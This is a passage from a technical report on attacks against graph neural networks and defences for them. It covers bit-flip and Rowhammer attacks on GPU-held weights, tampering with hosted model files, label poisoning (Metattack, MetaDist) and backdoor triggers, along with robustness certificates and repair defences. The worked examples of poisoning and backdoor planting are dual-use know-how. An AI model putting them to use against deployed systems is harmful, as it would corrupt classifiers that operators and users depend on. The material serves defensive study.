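| CiteSeer | 17 | 76 | 67 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | 54 | 91 | 83 | 83 |
| PubMed | 15 | 63 | 86 | 86 |

The guarantees also cover an owner who changes only the target, up to the limit q. With q set to 1% of the features, a certificate on PubMed covers changes to at most five of them. Nodes with a medium number of neighbours were the most robust. Each neighbour has more influence on a node with few neighbours, while an attacker has more records to change around a node with many.

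Flipping features may also change the node's true class. Twelve flips could delete a third of the words in an average CiteSeer paper. Robust training rewards a model for keeping its prediction even then, so some of the improvement may be over-robustness, where the prediction stays the same although the true class has changed.

The certificates have improved only modestly. Chen and colleagues track each hidden unit as a linear expression of the input features, which gives tighter limits than tracking only its highest and lowest values. With ten changes, this raised the share of certified PubMed nodes from 12.9% to 13.6%, and the gains on Cora and CiteSeer were smaller still. The method is also faster, and it improves collective certificates, which assume the attacker has to use one altered graph against all targets instead of a new one for each. On CiteSeer, no node had an individual certificate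 beyond 150 changes, but the collective certificate still protected some nodes at 1,000. The verifier of Liu and colleagues avoids the approximation and handles GraphSAGE, but it works best on small neighbourhoods.

### GCORN

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, limit how much a network's weights can amplify a change in the features. If node u's features change by δ, a ReLU can't enlarge the change, so the scores of target v in a two-layer GCN move by at most

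$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\;\|W^{(0)}\|\;\|W^{(1)}\|\;\|\delta\|$$

where ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch a vector. Their model, GCORN, keeps each weight matrix close to orthonormal, which makes this factor about 1. During training it repeatedly replaces W with a corrected version, in the simplest case

$$W \leftarrow W\big(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - W^{\mathsf T}W)\big)$$

A direction that W stretches by 0.5 is stretched by 0.69 after one step, 0.87 after two and 0.98 after three. With exactly orthonormal weights and an own coefficient of 0.20, an owner who changes five words could lower the margin by at most 0.20 × √5 × √2 ≈ 0.63. (The √2 is there because the margin is the difference between two scores.)

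Orthonormal weights also limit how large the margin can be, so the defence helps only if it reduces sensitivity more than it reduces the margin. The theorem that Abbahaddou and colleagues prove for feature attacks doesn't establish that it does, partly because the theorem measures stretching in other ways, and by those measures an orthonormal matrix can still have a large factor. The evidence for GCORN therefore comes from experiments, which gave the following accuracies in per cent.

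| Dataset | GCN, gradient attack | GCORN, gradient attack | GCN, Nettack | GCORN, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 68.3 |
| CiteSeer | 52.3 | 65.6 | 55.8 | 77.5 |
| PubMed | 66.1 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| OGB-arXiv | 67.5 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 |

The gradient attack changed features across the graph, while Nettack attacked 40 chosen targets. GCORN beat the undefended GCN in every case and beat the four other defences in most cases. But each Nettack target accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences under that attack amount to two or three nodes.

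GCORN has to be part of the model from the start of training. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) describes RobustCRF, which works on models already in use. It leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts each prediction to agree better with the predictions for slightly different versions of the same input.

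## Corrupting the stored weights of a trained model

An attacker who changes a trained model's weights can leave the graph unchanged. Every account then keeps its features and friends, so a defence that checks for odd edges or unusual accounts won't detect the attack. The certificates from earlier sections don't help either, because they apply only when the weights are intact.

### How far a changed weight reaches

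In the linearised GCN, suppose the weight that connects word i to class c changes by δ. The score of node v for class c then changes by

$$\delta\,[\hat{A}^k X]_{vi}$$

The second factor measures how much word i occurs at v and within k hops of it, with each account's use scaled by its influence coefficient. Changing one weight for the word therefore affects every account that uses it or is within k hops of an account that does. On the path c–a–v–b, changing a weight for a word that only v uses affects all four accounts. The change is 0.389δ for v, 0.340δ for b, 0.222δ for a and 0.136δ for c.

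Weights nearer the output can affect more nodes. In the full GCN, a last-layer weight affects every node where a particular hidden unit is active at that node or a neighbour. Some models also add a bias, a trained constant, to each class's score. A large enough bias for "genuine" would make the model classify every node as genuine. *DeepHammer* (2020) reports a similar effect in image classifiers, where bit flips chosen only to lower accuracy pushed almost all images into one class.

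### What one bit is worth

The damage a flipped bit can do depends on how the computer stores the number. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for its sign, 8 for an exponent and 23 for a fraction, like scientific notation in base two. For example, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by about four billionths. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, which gives about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

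To save memory, many operators store weights as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127 and multiply them by a common scale to recover approximate values, a technique called quantisation. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, the scale is about 0.004 and a weight of 0.05 is stored as 13. Flipping the highest bit of 13 gives −115, which represents about −0.45. This is a large change to the weight, but its magnitude is still below the layer's maximum of 0.5.

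A ReLU limits the damage from a huge weight in the first layer if the weight is negative. It sets the hidden unit to zero at every account where the word occurs nearby, so the model loses only one of its 16 hidden units there. If the weight is positive, the unit's output is large enough at those accounts to outweigh all the others.

### Bit flips in graph networks

Kummer and colleagues tested 8-bit graph networks against a standard attack from image classification. The attack uses gradients to find promising bits, tries flipping them, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats. The table compares it with at least as many random flips. The first two rows give accuracy, and the last two give AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

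| Task and model | Before | After the attack | Flips in the attack | After random flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.77 | 0.12 | 9 | 0.74 | 63 |
| CiteSeer, graph attention network | 0.58 | 0.14 | 10 | 0.48 | 63 |
| Molecules that inhibit HIV, GIN | 0.71 | 0.50 | 953 | 0.53 | 953 |
| Toxic molecules, GIN | 0.58 | 0.57 | 2,662 | 0.58 | 2,662 |

On the toxicity task, the attack did barely more damage than random bit flips, even after 2,662 flips, far more than the practical limit of 24 to 50 that Kummer and colleagues cite. But the toxicity model was only slightly better than guessing before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose, and the HIV model is better evidence of resistance.

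These two tasks classify whole molecules and depend on telling different structures apart. This report is about node classification, so the first two rows matter more. Flipping nine of 1.6 million bits made the GCN on Cora less accurate than guessing at random among seven classes. Quantisation therefore doesn't protect a node classifier from an attacker who can choose which bits to flip.

Kummer and colleagues exploited GIN's design to attack the molecule models with fewer flips. GIN passes the sum of the neighbours' representations through a small neural network. If every neighbour sends the number 1, a node with two neighbours receives 2 and a node with three receives 3. GIN can distinguish these nodes only if the small network gives different outputs for 2 and 3. A function that never gives two different inputs the same output is called injective, and the attack is designed to make the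 small network lose this property.

The attack first picks two batches of inputs, X_a and X_b, for which the model's outputs differ as much as possible. It then looks for flips that make the outputs alike:

$$\min_{\hat W}\; L\big(\Phi(X_a;\hat W),\,\Phi(X_b;\hat W)\big)$$

where Φ is the model, Ŵ its weights after the flips and L the difference between the two outputs. The true labels don't appear in the formula, so the attacker doesn't need them.

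Across eight datasets, this attack reduced GIN to nearly random output with fewer than 33 bit flips on average, within the cited limit. It remained highly destructive when the attacker could choose inputs from only 1% of the training data. It didn't always beat the standard attack, which matched it on a network of GitHub users and slightly outperformed one version of it on a dataset of scientific collaborations. All eight tasks classify whole graphs, so the results don't show how well the attack would work against a prediction for one node.

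### A gradual search for vulnerable bits

In *Bit-Flip Fault Attack*, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2025) studied node classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. Their attack chooses a layer, picks random weights in it and uses gradients to select one bit to flip in each. It targets more weights until accuracy falls far enough.

One flip in the last layer lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on Cora from 79.8% to 66%. Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao describe this drop of about 14 percentage points as a 17% loss, which is relative to the original accuracy. On PubMed, one flip lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 71%.

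The search lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than random flips did in five of the six combinations of model and dataset tested. In the sixth, a graph attention network on Cora, accuracy fell to 51% with the search and 74% with random flips. Some of the paper's flip counts are doubtful. For an error rate of 10% in GraphSAGE's first layer on Cora, it lists 22,928 flips, but that is the number of weights in the whole layer.

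The assumptions about access are harder to accept. The attacker is assumed to have physical access to the specialised chip that runs the model, and to watch its memory traffic to work out which layer is running. The attacker is also assumed to know nothing about the model or its training data, yet to have the test data and the gradients. Calculating the gradients would normally require the current weights, and someone with the weights, the test data and the chip would be more like an insider than an outside user.

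Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, showed that a bit-flip attack doesn't need gradients. Quantised models usually keep a few numbers, such as biases, in a more precise format. In ResNet18, an image classifier, flipping one random bit in these numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect.

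Their attack, CoarseHammer, therefore targets any bit in these high-precision parts. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its weights, gradients or data. When the attacker could place flips freely, the attack reduced six image and audio classifiers and four language models to chance accuracy in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. On a real server, it brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within about two points of chance.

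Abumandour and colleagues didn't test a graph network. A quantised GCN with high-precision biases could have the same weakness, and its output biases affect every node's prediction. But CoarseHammer is poorly suited to changing one node's prediction, because it damages as much of the model's computation as possible.

### From simulated flips to real memory

Most experiments on graph networks change the stored weights in software. Whether an attacker could change them from outside depends largely on the hardware. The best-known route is Rowhammer, in which very frequent access to one row of memory disturbs bits in neighbouring rows.

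In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. They found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. In their scenario, the attacker takes turns with the victim on the same GPU and has only ordinary user rights. One flip in a 16-bit weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. None of the five models they attacked was a graph neural network.

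The attack also required the operator to have switched off error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors. All eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC corrects. Lin and colleagues report that ECC slows this GPU by up to 10% and reduces its memory capacity by 6.25%. They saw no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100, which uses a different type of memory.

Later attacks overcame several of these limits. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to corrupt the tables that record which program owns which part of the GPU's memory. This gave the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory, and then to the host computer. An attacker with that access is no longer limited by the number of flips, because ordinary writes can replace any weight. The attack also cut image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing the weights,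 by altering one instruction in a shared software library. Checking the weights would not detect this. Two cloud providers that the group examined had ECC off by default on such GPUs.

Other groups reached similar results. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes GeForge, which produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and took control of the host. In September, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported far more flips than any earlier GPU attack. The table uses the flip rates from that paper. The last column estimates how many vulnerable bits a GCN the size of Kipf and Welling's would contain if it were stored at a random place in memory. That model has 23,040 weights of 32 bits each, which take up only 92 kilobytes.

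| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Vulnerable bits in the GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | 0.001 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | 0.004 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | 0.07 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 10 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 32 |

At the 2025 rate, a randomly placed GCN would contain a vulnerable bit about once in 700 placements. Attackers can improve these odds by steering the victim's data into vulnerable memory, as GPUHammer did. At the latest rates, several of the GCN's bits would be vulnerable without steering. But the attacker wouldn't choose which ones, and only one bit in 32 is the highest bit of an exponent.

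GPUThor also weakens the case for relying on ECC. This type of ECC corrects one wrong bit in a small block and detects two, but three can get past it. With ECC off, the four GPUs showed 387 double flips and two triple flips within such blocks. With ECC on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. It could also take control of the computer, partly because the GPU kept running for about ten milliseconds after detecting an error. ECC still repairs nearly all silent changes to individual weights, but it can no longer be relied on to stop an attacker from taking over the machine and rewriting the model.

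### Tampering with a hosted model

An attacker who can write to the model's file can change the weights without Rowhammer. Many companies upload their models to a cloud service, which loads the file from storage and answers queries. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Securing Graph Neural Networks in MLaaS* that incorrect access settings or a malicious employee could let someone alter or replace the file. The change also remains after a restart, whereas a bit flip in working memory disappears when the operator reloads a clean file.

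The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weight file that changes if any bit of the file changes. An operator who controls the server can compare the file's hash with a trusted copy of the hash before loading the model. A customer who can only send queries can't do this check, and a dishonest operator could send them the hash of the clean file.

Wu and colleagues instead check the model's behaviour. Before uploading it, the owner finds nodes whose predictions are especially sensitive to the weights, called fingerprint nodes, and records those predictions. The score for node i adds up the sizes of the loss's derivatives with respect to the weights θ_j:

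$$\Phi_i=\sum_j\left\|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\theta_j}\right\|$$

The owner later queries these nodes, and a changed answer reveals tampering. The table shows the percentage of the time that a single query detected tampering in a two-layer GCN.

| Tampering | Cora, random node | Cora, fingerprint node | PubMed, random node | PubMed, fingerprint node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent bit of a random parameter | 3 | 71 | 56 | 81 |
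| Bias in the last layer | 38 | 50 | 77 | 100 |
| Replacement with a model trained on a corrupted graph | 35 | 59 | 100 | 100 |

Fingerprint nodes usually did better than random nodes, but on CiteSeer a random node detected changes to a first-layer bias 73% of the time and a fingerprint node only 43%. The 3% on Cora looks too low, because Wu and colleagues counted only bit flips that lowered accuracy by more than 5%, and a drop of that size should change at least 4% of the test predictions.

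An attacker who also controls the server's replies could recognise fingerprint queries and answer them correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore choose the fingerprint nodes partly at random. If the owner uses m of the graph's N nodes as fingerprints and the attacker prepares correct answers for M nodes, the probability that the attacker has an answer for every fingerprint is about (M/N)^m. On Cora, with five fingerprints and 270 prepared answers, this probability is about one in 100,000.

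They add that preparing correct answers for nearly all nodes would make the attack meaningless, which is true for an attacker who wants to ruin the whole model but not for one who wants a single account misclassified. That attacker could answer every query correctly except those about the target, and the check would detect this only if the target happened to be a fingerprint. The detection rates for bit flips also exclude small changes by design, so they are weak evidence about attacks on a single node.

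### Repairing the weights

An operator who controls the server may want to repair the model as well as detect the damage. *Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence that works on a trained 8-bit network without retraining it.

1. It sets the smallest 75% of the weights to zero. Attacks tend to choose weights near zero, and the defence can later repair these by setting them back to zero.
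2. It rescales some neurons so that flips in their weights do more damage. These honeypots attract an attack that looks for the most harmful bits, and the operator keeps a safe copy of their weights.
3. It stores a hash for each layer and for each row and column of its weight matrix. If one weight changes, the hashes of its row and column no longer match, which gives its position.
4. It restores a damaged honeypot from the copy. For other weights, it reverses the highest bits if the value is outside the layer's normal range, or else sets the weight to zero. The layer's hash then shows whether the repair is exact.

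Several flips are harder to locate than one. If 15 flips hit different rows and columns of one matrix, the mismatched hashes leave 225 possible positions.

In 2,160 experiments with up to 55 bit flips, Crossfire was 21.8% more likely than competing defences to restore the exact original network. After 15 flips by the attack on injectivity, it restored the network exactly in 41% of cases, compared with 5% for the next-best defence. Exact repair matters less if the model still predicts well, and Crossfire recovered over 99% of prediction quality after up to 55 flips by this attack.

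The experiments used the two attacks from the 2023 paper, neither of which tries to avoid honeypots, and covered only GIN models that classify molecules. For a small node classifier, the operator may find it easier to keep a clean copy of the whole model and reload it. Crossfire already needs storage that the attacker can't reach, and an 8-bit GCN for Cora takes up just 23 kilobytes. Kummer and colleagues argue that reloading a model is often slow, but this is less convincing for one so small.

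### Aiming a weight change at one node

Researchers have flipped bits in the stored weights of image classifiers to change the prediction for a single input. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) looks for flips that make the model misclassify one chosen image while keeping its accuracy on others. *Aegis* (2023) considers an earlier attack of this kind stealthier than attacks that need a special pattern in the input. But when *DeepNcode* (2024) repeated the earlier attack on one combination of network and dataset, the attack worked once in 200 attempts.

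Changing the prediction for only one node is harder in a graph because nearby nodes share much of their input. To flip the prediction for v on the four-account path by changing the weight of a word that only v uses, an attacker must lower the word's contribution to v's signal by 2.10. The same change lowers a's margin from 0.407 to −0.059 and c's from 0.060 to −0.225, so the predictions for a and c flip too. In a linear model, corrupting v's own features to flip its prediction has exactly the same side effects.

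Changing several weights together can cancel some of the side effects, but not for every target. In a linearised GCN, if v's row of Â^kX is a weighted sum of other nodes' rows, no change to W can alter v's scores without altering another node's. Cora has 2,708 nodes but only 1,433 features, so this is true of at least 1,275 nodes. The other nodes' predictions may still stay the same if their margins are wide enough. But cancelling side effects may require changing hundreds of weights, too many for an attacker limited to a few dozen flips.

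Work on correcting models suggests what the side effects are in practice. In *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took a node that a trained model misclassified and adjusted the weights until the model classified it correctly. An attacker would instead start with a correctly classified node and adjust the weights until the model misclassified it. The table shows how much one such correction changed accuracy across the test set, on average.

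| Dataset | GCN before | GCN after | GCN's loss, points | Loss for a network that ignores edges, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 89.4 | 84.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Reddit | 95.5 | 75.2 | 20.3 | 2.5 |
| Flickr | 51.2 | 13.9 | 37.3 | 10.1 |
| OGB-arXiv | 70.2 | 23.7 | 46.5 | 7.5 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the larger losses in GCNs to message passing, which spreads the effect of the new weights. Their simple correction was not designed to protect other predictions, so a careful attacker could do less damage to them. *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) presents a method designed to protect them, but on Amazon Photo it only reduced the loss of accuracy from about 65% to 44%.

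A better solution was to leave the graph network's weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues attached a small second network that sees only a node's own features, added its output to the graph network's scores, and made the correction in the second network. When *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training* combined this design with its own method for GraphSAGE, accuracy rose slightly after the correction on seven of eight datasets.

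An attacker can therefore aim a change to a model fairly precisely, but this method requires adding and training a component. Someone who can replace the model's file could do that, or could add a rule that recognises the target and returns the wrong class, but someone who can only flip a few bits could do neither. The bit-flip attacks on graph networks described here all aim to lower overall accuracy, and none selects flips to change the prediction for one node.

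## Corrupting the weights through the training data

An attacker who can't reach the operator's memory or files can still change the weights if the operator trains on data the attacker has influenced. Every prediction uses the same weights, so one wrong label can change the prediction for a target that has no path to the mislabelled account.

### How a distant label reaches the target

On the four-account path c–a–v–b, suppose v, a and b use only the word "recipe" and c uses only "giveaway". Two other accounts, p and q, have no friends at all. Account p uses only "recipe" and has the label +1, and account q uses only "giveaway" and has the label −1. If the operator fits a two-layer linearised GCN to these two labels by least squares, "recipe" gets a weight of +1 and "giveaway" a weight of −1. These are the signals from the earlier examples, so v's margin is again 0.815. Written in terms of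 the labels, it is

$$M_v = 0.951\,y_p + 0.136\,y_q$$

because v, a and b have a combined influence coefficient of 0.951 and c has 0.136. If an attacker gets a moderator to label p as −1, the margin falls to −1.087 and the model misclassifies v, although nothing in v's neighbourhood has changed. The label on p counts more than the features of any single account near v. With ten labelled accounts that use only "recipe", each label would have a coefficient of 0.095, and the attacker would have to flip five.

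Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, use the general form of this calculation to plan attacks:

$$\text{score}(v) = \hat{x}_v\,(\hat{X}^{\mathsf T}\hat{X}+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat{X}^{\mathsf T}\,y$$

Here X̂ contains the rows of Â²X for the labelled nodes, x̂_v is the target's row, y contains the labels and λ penalises large weights. The terms before y multiply out to a fixed list of coefficients, one per labelled node. These coefficients depend on the nodes' averaged features, and the formula doesn't include the number of hops to the target.

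Features and edges can affect the weights too, but only through the training loss, which is a sum over labelled nodes. Each term depends on one labelled node and its k-hop neighbourhood, so an unlabelled account's features affect the weights only if the account is within k hops of a labelled one. This is consistent with Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that poisoning attacks make most of their edge changes around the training nodes.

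### The two-level problem

A poisoning attacker chooses a changed graph G′, and the operator then trains on it:

$$\max_{G'\in\Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

Φ(G) is the set of graphs the attacker can produce within the budget, and L_atk measures the damage to the trained model f. The attacker chooses a graph at the outer level, and the operator trains the model at the inner level.

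Measuring the exact effect of a candidate set of changes requires training a model on the changed graph. Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes form 3.9 million pairs that could gain or lose an edge, and a budget of 5% of its edges allows 399 changes, so an attacker can't try every combination. The attacker also can't follow a gradient in small steps, because an edge is either present or absent. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) notes that two-level optimization problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear. Nettack avoids the inner problem, which is training the model, by keeping its surrogate's weights fixed.

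### Separating the two effects of an edit

In transductive learning, the model trains on the same graph that it later classifies, so one new edge can change both the target's neighbourhood and the weights. The chain rule splits the total effect on the attacker's loss:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dG}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial f}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial G}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{dG}\right)$$

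The first term in the brackets is the effect with the weights fixed, the only effect an evasion attack can use. The second term is the effect through training. An edge between two accounts far from the target contributes only to the second term.

To measure the two effects separately, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a graph in which the Metattack method had changed 25% of the edges. Each model then classified the nodes in both graphs, with these accuracies in per cent:

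| Weights trained on | Clean graph | Poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 85 | 83 |
| Poisoned graph | 52 | 49 |

The poisoned edges lowered accuracy by only two points when the weights were clean, but the poisoned weights lowered it by 33 points even on the clean graph. Restoring the original edges after training would therefore help little. However, Metattack chose these edges to disrupt training. An evasion attack chooses edges to exploit trained weights, and does far more damage through the first term than these edges did.

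The same paper also tested an attack that ignored the second term when choosing edges. Changing 5% of Cora-ML's edges this way and then retraining the GCN raised its error rate from 16.6% to only 17.2%, while the full method raised it to 24.5%.

### Metattack and its successors

Metattack treats the graph as a hyperparameter and computes how changing it would affect the loss after training. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* describes the steps.

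1. Train a linearised GCN on the known labels and use its predictions as stand-in labels for the other nodes.
2. Train a fresh surrogate for 100 steps on the current graph, storing every step.
3. Work backwards through the stored steps to find how the final loss on the unlabelled nodes depends on each possible edge.
4. Add or remove the edge with the largest effect, provided the degree distribution stays similar and no node loses its last edge. Then return to step 2.

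The attacker needs the features, the edges and the training labels, but not the operator's model. The table gives a GCN's error rate, in per cent, after training on the altered graph. The random changes remove edges within a class or add edges between classes.

| Edges changed | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| 1%, Metattack | 17.0 | 29.2 | 11.4 |
| 5%, random | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
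| 5%, Metattack | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| 10%, Metattack | 34.5 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

After Metattack changed 5% of CiteSeer's edges, the GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignores edges. But the attack needs many changes, and on Cora-ML about a fifth of them were deletions, which outsiders can seldom make. It is also a poor way to change the prediction for one particular node. On Cora-ML, 399 changes raised the average node's chance of misclassification by eight percentage points, whereas five changes aimed at a single node succeeded about half the time in tests by Ngo and colleagues. On PubMed, an approximation of Metattack that needs less computation raised the error rate only from 13.8% to 16.4% with 5% of the edges changed.

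Later attacks use the budget more effectively. Metattack's loss gives a node a gradient proportional to 1 − q, where q is the model's probability for the class that the attacker takes to be correct. The gradient is largest for nodes that the model already misclassifies with confidence, so Metattack wastes changes on them. GraD replaced this factor with q(1 − q), which is largest for nodes whose classification is uncertain.

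*Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) presents MetaDist, which also concentrates on nodes whose predicted class is uncertain. It compares a "teacher" model, first trained on the clean graph, with a "student" trained on the poisoned one, and looks for edge changes that increase the difference between their predicted probabilities. It also updates the teacher slightly after each change. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent after each attack changed 5% of the edges.

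| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Metattack | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

Peng and Xu credit MetaDist's success partly to larger gradients, but the benefit more likely comes from how the gradients differ between nodes, because multiplying every gradient by the same number wouldn't change which edge ranks first. The attack is weaker against models unlike its surrogate. On Cora, the accuracy of a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fell only from 84.4% to 78.6%. The accuracy of ProGNN, one of the edge-reweighting defences, fell from 85.0% to 78.7%.

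### Flipped labels

Changing labels leaves every feature and edge intact, so in a GCN it affects predictions only through the weights. Labels can be easy to corrupt because many operators buy them from crowd workers or rely on users' reports. Lingam and colleagues tried every possible single-label flip on a very small version of Cora-ML, and the most damaging one lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%.

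Lingam and colleagues also found flaws in how earlier studies had tested label attacks. Those studies used default training settings that suited clean labels, gave every class the same number of labels, left out defended models and didn't report how results varied between data splits. These choices made the attacks hard to judge, and the first two exaggerated their strength. The studies also helped the defender by giving the operator clean labels for the validation set, which is used to tune the model, and making that set much larger than the training set. An operator with 500 clean labels would train on them. When Lingam and colleagues corrected all the problems, the attacks were about 9% less effective on average. One attack that its creators had presented as the strongest did no better than random flips when it changed 5% or 15% of the labels.

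Their own attacks were stronger. Under the least-squares formula, the effects of separate label flips add up, so once the attacker has chosen a wrong class for each node, the best set is the flips with the largest individual effects. In one test on Cora-ML, an untuned GCN's accuracy was 74.5% after about 7 of the 140 training labels were flipped, 67.0% after 14 flips and 47.8% after 42. The attacker in these experiments knew the whole graph and every node's true label, including the test nodes' labels, so the results describe a worst case.

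Attacks that only swapped labels between two classes usually did more damage to tuned models than attacks that could use any class, partly because the freer attacks overfitted the surrogate model. Concentrating the wrong labels in one class also helps the attacker. If an attacker changes 60% of one class's labels and spreads them evenly over six wrong classes, the correct label still leads each wrong one by 40% to 10%, but if they all go to one wrong class, that class leads by 60% to 40%.

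Defences against random labelling errors may not stop deliberate ones. RTGNN is a defence whose creators reported good results with up to 40% of labels wrong, but its performance fell sharply when Lingam and colleagues chose 10% of the labels to flip. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) proposes a defence that trains against deliberately chosen flips and tries to detect them. It still describes label poisoning on graphs as underexplored.

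### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker first corrupts the training data so that the model associates a trigger, such as a rare word or a small group of planted accounts, with a chosen class. Later, the attacker attaches the trigger to a target. Until then the model can behave normally, so ordinary accuracy tests may not detect the backdoor.

The least-squares example shows how the stages reinforce each other. Suppose a labelled account r, whose correct label is −1, has three friends, and neither r nor its friends use any word for which the model has learned a weight. The attacker gets one friend, whose only friend is r, to use the unused word "zephyr". The word reaches r with a coefficient of 0.265, so the model fits r's label by giving "zephyr" a weight of −1/0.265 ≈ −3.77.

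The margin of v is still 0.815, but it falls to −0.288 if the attacker links v to a planted account that uses "zephyr". In the earlier example, a planted account needed an extreme signal to flip this prediction by itself, and a cap on its features would have stopped it. Here a single ordinary word is enough, because the attacker has made the model oversensitive to it. With a penalty on large weights of λ = 0.1, the attacker would need to prepare three labelled accounts like r instead of one.

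This example is a clean-label attack, in which every training label remains correct. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) presents one for graphs. Checking the labels by hand would reveal nothing wrong, so the operator also has to look for odd features or links.

A backdoor requires more access than ordinary poisoning, because the attacker must influence both the training data and something at or near the target. A fraudster has both kinds of access if they can create accounts before the operator retrains the model and link those accounts to others afterwards.

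### Shared training and downloaded models

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends the resulting weights, or changes to them, to a server that averages them. Lingam and colleagues describe this as a setting in which any participant could use poisoned labels. A dishonest participant could also send false weights without training on any data. If ten banks contribute equally, one bank can move a shared weight by 0.1 by submitting a value that is off by 1. The server can limit the size of each submission, but a bank that trains on mislabelled accounts may send changes small enough to fall within the limit.

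An operator who downloads a pretrained model also depends on whoever trained it. The operator can use a hash to check that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher's training data were clean. If the operator retrains only the last layer, any corruption in the earlier layers remains. How common this attack becomes depends on whether general-purpose pretrained graph models become widely used, and Bahi considers the evidence for them "suggestive rather than settled".

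Many graph systems already use pretrained language models. Gosch and colleagues, for example, used one to turn the abstracts in Cora-ML into features. A corrupted language model could alter the features of every node, in training and at inference, without touching the graph network's own weights.

### Certificates against poisoning

A poisoning certificate has to cover every model that could result from training on data with a permitted change. Gosch and colleagues use the fact that, as a network's layers widen, training it becomes equivalent to fitting a support vector machine, a classifier whose solution satisfies a known set of conditions. The search for a harmful data change has a training problem nested inside it, and replacing that inner problem with these conditions leaves a single problem that a standard solver can handle. If the solver proves that no permitted change reverses the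 target's score, the prediction is safe.

The certificate covers small changes to features, including backdoors in which the attacker also changes the target's features. Even when the attacker could alter every labelled node, the graph networks kept more guaranteed predictions than a network that ignores edges. The guarantees are close to the best possible for small changes but looser for large ones. The guarantees don't cover new edges, so they don't apply to a trigger made of planted accounts.

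Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, adapted the method to flipped labels and removed the approximations. For an infinitely wide network, if the method cannot guarantee a prediction, a successful attack exists. They tested a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled nodes. With one flip, the PageRank-based model of Klicpera and colleagues was guaranteed to classify 79% of nodes correctly whichever label was flipped, and GraphSAGE 53%. With four flips, no model guaranteed a correct prediction for any node, so an attacker who could choose any four of the 20 labels could change the prediction for any one target, wherever it was in the graph.

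An attacker who must use the same flips against all targets does less damage. In that case, one flip left at least 86% of a GCN's predictions unchanged, two left at least 56% and three left at least 47%. The share then stayed nearly level up to about six flips, and Sabanayagam and colleagues couldn't explain why.

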